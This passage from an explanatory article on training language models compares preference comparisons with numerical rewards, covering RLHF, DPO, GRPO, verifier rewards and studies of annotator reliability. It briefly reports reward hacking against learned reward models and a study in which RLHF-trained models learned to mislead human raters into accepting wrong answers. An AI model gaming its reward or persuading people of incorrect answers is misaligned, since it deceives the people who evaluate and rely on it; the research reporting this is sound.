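# Preference comparisons and numerical rewards for training language models to reason

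## Two kinds of feedback and how a language model is trained on them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then usually to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Feedback on the model's own answers comes only after these steps. The model writes answers, a person or a program judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better kind of answer more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.

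The judgment can be a comparison (this answer is better than that one) or a score (this answer gets 1, that one gets 0). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed around comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses scores from a checking program and has become the usual way to train models on mathematics and code. Even on a very small problem, the two kinds of judgment capture different information about the same answers.

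### One problem, three answers

Suppose we ask a policy how many positive divisors 360 has, and it produces three answers. In the short answer, it factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. In the self-checking answer, it does the same, then confirms the result by listing the divisors in pairs, from 1 and 360 to 18 and 20, and counting twelve pairs. In the wrong answer, it factorises 360 correctly but doesn't add one to the exponents, so it multiplies 3 × 2 × 1 and gets 6.

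An annotator who likes brevity might judge them like this:

| Signal | Short answer | Self-checking answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | best | middle | worst |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Verifier | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking breaks down into three *preference pairs*, each made of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The short answer is preferred to the self-checking one as a matter of taste and to the wrong one because its arithmetic is correct, but the two labels look identical. The labels also don't show that 24 is correct, since three wrong answers ranked by how close they came would produce labels of the same form.

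The ratings do preserve the difference, with one gap of 1 point and another of 4. How much those gaps mean depends on how evenly the annotator uses the scale. A stricter annotator might rate the same answers 4, 3 and 1.

A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer, here by comparing the final number with 24. It scores only whether that number is correct. Finding the twelve pairs of divisors earns no credit, and the wrong answer gets a 0, the same as gibberish would, even though it is one step away from a full solution.

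### Ordinal and cardinal information

Comparisons are *ordinal*, meaning that they fix only the order of the answers. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves every comparison unchanged. With *cardinal* scores, the differences are also meaningful, so the scores can be changed only by choosing a new unit and zero point. This replaces $r$ by $ar + b$ with $a > 0$, as when converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

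This matters for training because reinforcement learning maximises an average. If the short answer is rated 5, the self-checking answer 4 and the wrong answer 1, a policy that always writes the self-checking answer averages 4, and a policy that writes the short answer half the time and the wrong one half the time averages 3. Raising each rating to the fourth power gives 625, 256 and 1. The order of the three answers stays the same, but the second policy now has the higher average, 313 to 256. Comparisons of single answers fit both sets of numbers equally well.

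Scores inferred from comparisons also cannot be reliably compared across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences between answers and the same best policy under the RLHF training objective. So a learned score of 2 on one problem and 1 on another does not establish that the first answer is better. A verifier's 0 and 1 have the same meaning on every problem. Within a single problem, however, they amount to an ordering with many ties, because any increasing relabelling of two values has the form $ar + b$.

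### From a judgment to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of its GPT-3 model. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts, using example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking made it faster to collect comparisons, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

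The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer replaced, and training widened the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This training used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the score difference. In the last step, the policy answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy.

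In this route, the policy therefore trains on numerical rewards rather than comparisons. The fitted model, not an annotator, determines the size of each reward.

Training with a verifier needs no annotators or reward model, so only the reinforcement learning step remains. It requires prompts with known answers, or programming tasks with tests. The policy writes an answer in a fixed format, for example with the final result in a box, and a program extracts the result, checks it and returns the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes this method for mathematics and a compiler with predefined test cases for code.

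That step is much the same on both routes. The algorithm estimates each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the advantage's size.

Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. The usual restraint is a penalty inside the objective:

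$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference (zero if they have not moved), and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, so a policy that moves too far may produce answers whose high scores are meaningless. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

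The worry about accuracy matters less with a verifier, because checking whether a number equals 24 works equally well on strange answers. Developers have accordingly weakened the $\beta$ term or removed it. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 when training its R1 models and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations now set $\beta$ to zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics under a rule-based verifier, also omits the term.

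### The DPO loss and the GRPO advantage

Two formulas recur throughout the literature on training from feedback. One works on preference pairs, the other on groups of scores.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above, whose best policy has a known form: the reference probability of each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy:

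$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Under Bradley–Terry a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The policy can then take the reward model's place. Write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference. The loss is

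$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over a dataset of preference pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is the same coefficient as before. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.63. The algorithm goes through a fixed set of pairs, as in ordinary supervised training, so it needs no new answers during training.

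Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs fresh answers all the time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO estimates what reward to expect with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, and such a network is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the end of the answer. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$, these receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

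$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the three answers about 360, the verifier's scores are 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the two correct answers each get an advantage of about 0.71 and the wrong one about −1.41. If all the scores are equal the denominator is zero. A very small constant keeps the division stable, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

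The advantages then enter an objective that the algorithm maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$. Together, the clip and the minimum remove any further gain from pushing the ratio beyond that range in the direction the answer's advantage favours. In the original version, each token (word-piece) has its own ratio, but all tokens of an answer share its advantage.

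An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group, so the group has to be large enough for a fair comparison. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. DeepSeek used 64 samples per prompt for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

### Why comparisons came first, and why reasoning moved to rules

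Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better, because they had found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also tested absolute scores, using a simulated judge that gave the true score of each clip. Even then, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a language model, using requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of these were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which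 have no answer key. Contractors both rated responses from 1 to 7 and ranked them, but the team trained on the rankings and used the ratings only for evaluation. The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The team acknowledged that comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal and suggested edits or written critiques as alternatives.

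Math answers can be checked against an answer key, but the first GRPO runs, in *DeepSeekMath*, used learned reward models instead. The paper presented the group-relative advantage as a good match for these models because they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* abandoned learned reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had observed that they were prone to *reward hacking* in long training runs, meaning that the policy raised its measured reward without doing the task better, and retraining them took a lot of computation. It replaced them with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for correctness and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way without supervised fine-tuning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for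 strong secondary-school students. Rule-based scores with GRPO soon became the default for reasoning tasks. However, *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes 1-or-0 rewards as simple but so sparse that they make training noisy, and lists preference-based rewards as a source of more nuanced guidance.

### How recent recipes combine the two

Few published recipes for general-purpose models use only one kind of feedback. The simplest way to combine the two is to train on one and then the other. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same project at the Allen Institute for AI, keeps that order for a reasoning model and reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

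DeepSeek instead used both signals within one run, depending on the type of prompt. In the last stage of R1's training, rules scored the reasoning problems and reward models scored everything else. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. To make them, it had its earlier model V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, averaged the results, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It trained the safety model on single answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. Over this stage the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on the mathematics examination rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Most of the improvement in reasoning had come in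 earlier stages.

Comparisons can also be used on checkable tasks, to separate attempts that a verifier scores equally. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-engineering agents whose attempts either pass all the tests or do not. When two attempts both pass, the policy itself compares them and favours the one that is more efficient and better grounded in the causes of the bug. This is the same kind of tie as the earlier one between the short and the self-checking answer, which the verifier both scored 1. The policy's verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, although agreement fell somewhat late in training.

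When no program can check the answer, some 2026 methods use a language model's comparisons directly as rewards. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge that compares each answer with a high-quality reference, as well as judges that grade an answer on its own. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise rewards for creative writing and health questions, with no human preference data. People preferred the trained model's writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) combines comparisons and individual scores in a single reward. A judge compares two answers criterion by criterion, and separate checks score each answer on whatever a program can verify.

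## How reliably people compare answers and how reliably they score them

One simple argument favours asking human judges for scores rather than comparisons. A developer can turn the ratings of the three answers about 360 into comparisons, but cannot recover the ratings from the comparisons. Processing a set of measurements can never add information about the thing measured, a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality. So estimates made from the derived comparisons cannot be more accurate than the best estimates made from the scores.

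That is true only of comparisons computed from scores. An annotator who reads two answers side by side makes a fresh judgment, which may contain less error than the difference between two separate scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014).

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers (how far is San Francisco from Austin?) or to compare (which of these two pairs of cities is farther apart?). They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had given the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. For the other two, rating taglines and rating search results, they measured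 how often workers disagreed with each other.

In the 2014 preprint, direct comparisons had fewer errors than scores on all seven tasks. The widest gap was on city distances, where the error was 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the seven tasks again, but with a 20% error for scored distances and scores slightly ahead on taglines. The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also gives 20% for scored distances. Each cell below gives the result for comparing, then the result for scoring.

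| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, revised | Median time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
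| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

The revised figures show a moderate advantage for comparing over scoring. The advantage is clear for circles and piano notes but small for spelling. Workers also finished the comparison version of every task in 27% to 56% less time. However, these times are for whole tasks, and workers may have given fewer answers in the comparison version because it presented the items in pairs.

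Comparing answers helps partly because raters use the same scale differently, and a single rater's standards can drift. If a rater grows stricter over an afternoon and starts giving a full point less, an answer scored at five o'clock gets a lower score than an equally good one scored at noon. When the rater sees both answers together, the strictness lowers both scores equally and their order does not change. Comparison does not remove a bias towards one kind of answer, such as a preference for longer ones.

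Part of the advantage also arises because the difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. When comparisons do better than converted scores, this therefore shows only that a comparison is less noisy than two scores combined. The 2015 preprint concluded that a comparison is less noisy than one score, but the journal version replaced this with the weaker claim.

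### The noise in each judgment

Fewer errors per judgment do not settle what to collect, because a score between 0 and 100 carries more detail than a single choice between two items. To weigh one against the other, Shah and colleagues assumed that each of $d$ items has a true quality. A score is that quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison shows which item looks better after noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ has disturbed the difference between the two qualities. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. The team then asked how large the average squared error per item is in the worst case, given the best possible method of estimation and a large number $n$ of judgments spread evenly over the items or pairs:

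$$E_{\text{scores}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of judgments. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise per judgment and on $\kappa$, not on how many labels are collected. Here $\kappa = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the best item the model allows beats the worst.

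$\kappa$ is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. As the items become more unequal, $p$ approaches 1, $\kappa$ approaches 0 and the upper bound grows without limit. Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 that the error itself also grows without limit if qualities can lie arbitrarily far apart, because near-certain outcomes are hard to tell apart. An answer that beats a rival 99.9% of the time and one that beats it 99.99% of the time will both usually win all of a hundred comparisons, although Bradley–Terry places them 2.3 units apart. Similarly, a few comparisons between a correct solution and a page of gibberish establish which is better, but thousands more reveal little about the size of the gap.

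The constants leave most practical cases undecided. When $p = 0.977$, $\kappa = 0.022$, and the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if a score is about 100 times as noisy as a comparison, and for scores only if a comparison is about 240 times as noisy as a score. Even at $\kappa = 0.25$, the two thresholds are about 9 and 70. The team did not determine the exact boundary. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

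The error in the estimated scores also depends on which pairs raters compare. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a line, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items, but if they cover all pairs evenly, it grows with the square. If the items fall into groups that nobody compares with each other, the data give no information about how the groups relate. Preference data for language models have this structure, since annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt.

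Shah and colleagues also tried the two methods on real data, for the three tasks that allowed it. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the true values and repeated this 100 times. Scores gave a marginally lower squared error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), where the raw errors had been close. Comparisons gave a lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330), and they recovered the order better on all three tasks. The distance result calls for some caution because the scores had a rank correlation with the truth of only 0.085, which corresponds to about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That is consistent with the original raw error but hard to reconcile with the revised one.

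They advise collecting a small sample of both comparisons and scores on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each, which avoids relying on the loose constants. This is feasible for reasoning tasks because mathematics has plenty of problems with known answers.

### Ratings that bend the scale

Random noise averages out over many labels, but a systematic distortion of the scale does not. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how such a distortion affects the policy. In their setting, the policy gives one answer to each prompt and receives one reward, and it has to learn from a fixed set of labels. The average rating is an increasing function $\bar h(r)$ of the true reward $r$, so raters put answers in the right order on average but may exaggerate or understate the differences between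 them.

Their worked example is $\bar h(r) = r^2$, with true rewards between 0 and 1. Two good answers worth 0.9 and 0.8 receive average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, while two poor ones worth 0.2 and 0.1 receive 0.04 and 0.01. The true rewards in each pair differ by 0.1, but the average ratings differ by 0.17 for the good answers and only 0.03 for the poor ones, a difference that raters' noise can easily hide. If that noise has a fixed size, averaging $n$ ratings determines $r^2$ to within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Near zero, this leaves an uncertainty of about $1/n^{1/4}$ in $r$.

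Ji and colleagues proved that with $n$ ratings, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward can fall as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$, even when the data cover every possible answer. With $n$ comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the shortfall falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. If the ratings cover only some answers, a standard cautious algorithm, which lowers its reward estimates for answers that are rare in the data, may never reach the best policy unless it is given the shape of the raters' noise. However, the constant in the bound for comparisons grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which is the same problem that arises when comparing very unequal items.

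All of this assumes that only ratings are distorted. When Ji and colleagues gave ratings and comparisons the same distortion, the advantage of comparisons disappeared. They compared how many ratings and how many comparisons it takes to identify the better of two answers to one prompt. The number of ratings is always less than $0.25\,\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in a rating. It therefore takes fewer ratings than comparisons whenever $\sigma$ is at most 2, which is already twice the width of the reward scale.

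This result depends partly on how the model treats comparisons. The model confines rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and uses a plain logistic function, so the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. A person comparing a correct sum with a wrong one would choose the correct one much more often. Ji and colleagues argue that human comparisons probably contain less bias, because training on them has worked well. That is plausible, but the success of a training method is indirect evidence about its labels.

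### The same raters, asked both ways

More direct evidence comes from studies in which the same people score and compare the same things. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each of three categories, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings. The advantage appeared in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and it tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities. Each expert had made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, but the advantage remained when the team equalised the number of judgments.

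The ratings were still useful because comparisons put the paintings in order but gave no common scale across categories. The team therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Two standard ways of turning the comparisons into scores differed by 0.28 points on the five-point scale without these fixed points, and by 0.16 with them.

Comparing does not always save much time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions fitted images. Comparing two captions took about 9.5 seconds on average, only slightly less than the 10.2 seconds for rating one, because the raters had twice as much to read. Any two raters agreed on 90% of comparisons between captions of the same image and 95% of those between captions of different images. They agreed on 85% of comparisons derived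 from their ratings. But the pairs from different images were easy, with an average quality gap of 2.6 points out of a possible 4, and each task had only ten questions. A proof takes far longer to read than a caption, so a rater who has to read two proofs before giving one label may well be slower than a rater who grades each separately.

Scores and comparisons can also disagree about the same answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings and direct comparisons of a small language model's responses. The verdict implied by the human ratings differed from the direct one in 58% of 500 pairs. Many of these differences may not be reversals, since "equal" was a possible verdict and raters often produced ties by giving the top mark. The team's reading of the examples suggests that people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when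 comparing. The raters did not agree especially well with each other either. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal".

Training on one kind of label also gave a model an advantage in evaluations that used the same kind. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the results, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated them, the comparison-trained system improved by 4 points and the rating-trained one by 5. A developer who tests a model with the same kind of label used to train it may therefore overestimate the gain.

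Some weaknesses of scores come from how developers ask for them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a protocol for judging machine translation in which raters score several translations side by side on a scale with labelled steps, so they can calibrate each score against the other translations. Clearer guidelines and a better scale made raters agree more with each other and with their own earlier judgments, even when they saw only one translation at a time. Raters were also faster when they saw two together, and showing three gave the best balance of time and quality.

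### Experts grading proofs

Few people are qualified to judge difficult reasoning. *QEDBENCH* (2026) needed 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training and more than 1,000 hours of work to grade university-level proofs written by language models. The evaluators used a six-step scale from 0 to 1, on which a fundamental logical failure scored 0.25 and a lapse in exposition scored 0.9. Two experts graded each solution where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

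How well such experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge. On the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained faulty logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight. *GTBench* (2026) found moderate agreement between two experts grading graph theory proofs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 and 0.52 under two ways of prompting the models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward good reasoning, because experts agree most about the final result, which a program can often check anyway, and much less about the steps in between.

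In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths and gave identical labels to 70 of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. Roughly half of the labels were ties. Agreement was higher than in *GTBench*, but the material and the statistics differ, so this does not show that comparing proofs is more reliable than grading them.

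### Ties, guesses and confident mistakes

Raters use the same label for a tie whether both answers are right, both are wrong or they could not tell which was better. Raters also disagree most often over ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters each chose one answer over the other, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

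Developers often discard ties, as Bansal and colleagues did before fitting their comparison-based reward model, which makes people's preferences look clearer than they were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and found that ties were more common between models of similar quality, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among nearly equal models. Ties may also depend on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties made up 30% to 40% of votes in its three datasets and were more common on very easy and highly objective questions. If two models both get a simple sum right, the vote is a tie even if one is much better at harder problems.

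Raters who cannot tell, or do not care, may guess instead. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this for people who vote on pairs of answers while using a chatbot. If a fully attentive user would prefer answer A with probability $p$, an actual user prefers it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for full attention. The votes alone cannot separate careless users from close answers. A 60% preference fits an attentive user who faces nearly equal answers ($\eta = 1$, $p = 0.6$), and it fits a mostly careless one who faces an obvious choice ($\eta = 0.2$, $p = 1$). Cai and Li's remedy is to draw the two answers from different models whose relative strength is already known. Users who rarely favour the stronger model are probably not paying attention, and the developer can leave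 out their votes.

Raters' guesses cancel out over enough votes, but confident mistakes that raters share do not, and training can make such mistakes more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks and from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, which is worse than tossing a coin. People approved of the answers more after RLHF, but the answers were not necessarily more correct, and people accepted wrong ones more often. When the model was trained on a reward that tracked correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

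Neither theory above covers the case where a fluent but wrong proof persuades most raters. Shah and colleagues assume that errors average to zero, and Ji and colleagues assume that better answers get higher ratings on average. Both assumptions fail here. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong conclusion more certain, and asking for comparisons instead of scores does not help, because raters still prefer the wrong proof.

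Raters can also notice an error and give it little weight. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) examined which of ten kinds of error explained people's overall quality scores. Refusing to answer counted most, while factual errors and inconsistencies counted much less. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is true should ask raters about that separately from its overall quality.

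People are at least partly aware of their limits in checking answers. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to verify a complex one. However, the expert judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), who marked proofs correct or incorrect and gave written reasons, flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. Partway through the project, the team also began showing them issue summaries written by a language model, which the judges found made them faster and better at spotting errors.

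*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that such help is limited, because a person still has to operate the tools and interpret their output, and a long enough solution will exceed anyone's capacity to do so. Proof assistants such as Lean check the whole proof, so no one has to follow every step. But many tasks are hard to translate into formal language, and someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question.

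## Building a reward model from comparisons or from ratings

Developers train a reward model either on comparisons, normally with the Bradley–Terry model, or on ratings, with ordinary regression. In both cases the reward model gives each answer a number, but the number's meaning depends on the training.

### Deriving the two losses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind Bradley–Terry. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed true score $r(x,y)$. An annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

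$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

A normal distribution would give the Thurstone model instead. Because every answer has a single score, both models rule out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair, and its negative logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum gives the loss

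$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

with $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers, as in the DPO loss, which has the same form.

Ratings need no theory of how people choose. If $s$ is the rating an annotator gave, the network minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2\big]$$

Regression moves each score towards a target and stops when it gets there. If the short answer about 360 has a rating of 5 and the network gives it 5.5, training lowers the score, even though the answer is the best of the three. The Bradley–Terry loss has no target and instead raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient on each score has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is the probability the network gave to the opposite label. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal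 and shrinks as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero.

### Large gaps look alike

Near-certain outcomes are hard to tell apart, and under Bradley–Terry this difficulty begins at fairly small reward gaps. The last column below shows which gaps are possible if the estimated probability is off by up to one percentage point.

| Score gap | Probability that the better answer wins | Losses in 1,000 comparisons | Gaps within one percentage point |
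|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 119 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 18 | 3.5 to 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 2 or 3 | 4.4 and above |

Sun and colleagues derive the general rule that the error in the reward gap is roughly the error in the probability $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, so the same error in $p$ produces a much larger error in the gap as $p$ approaches 1. They conclude that comparisons should pair answers of fairly similar quality.

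That advice fits reasoning tasks poorly. In the derivation above, all the randomness comes from differences between annotators, so the gap measures how much they disagree. Almost all competent annotators will prefer a correct solution to one with a slip in the last line, and will also prefer it to gibberish, so these comparisons give little information about which failure is worse. Ratings can show the difference directly if annotators use the scale with some care.

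### Scores that have meaning only within a prompt

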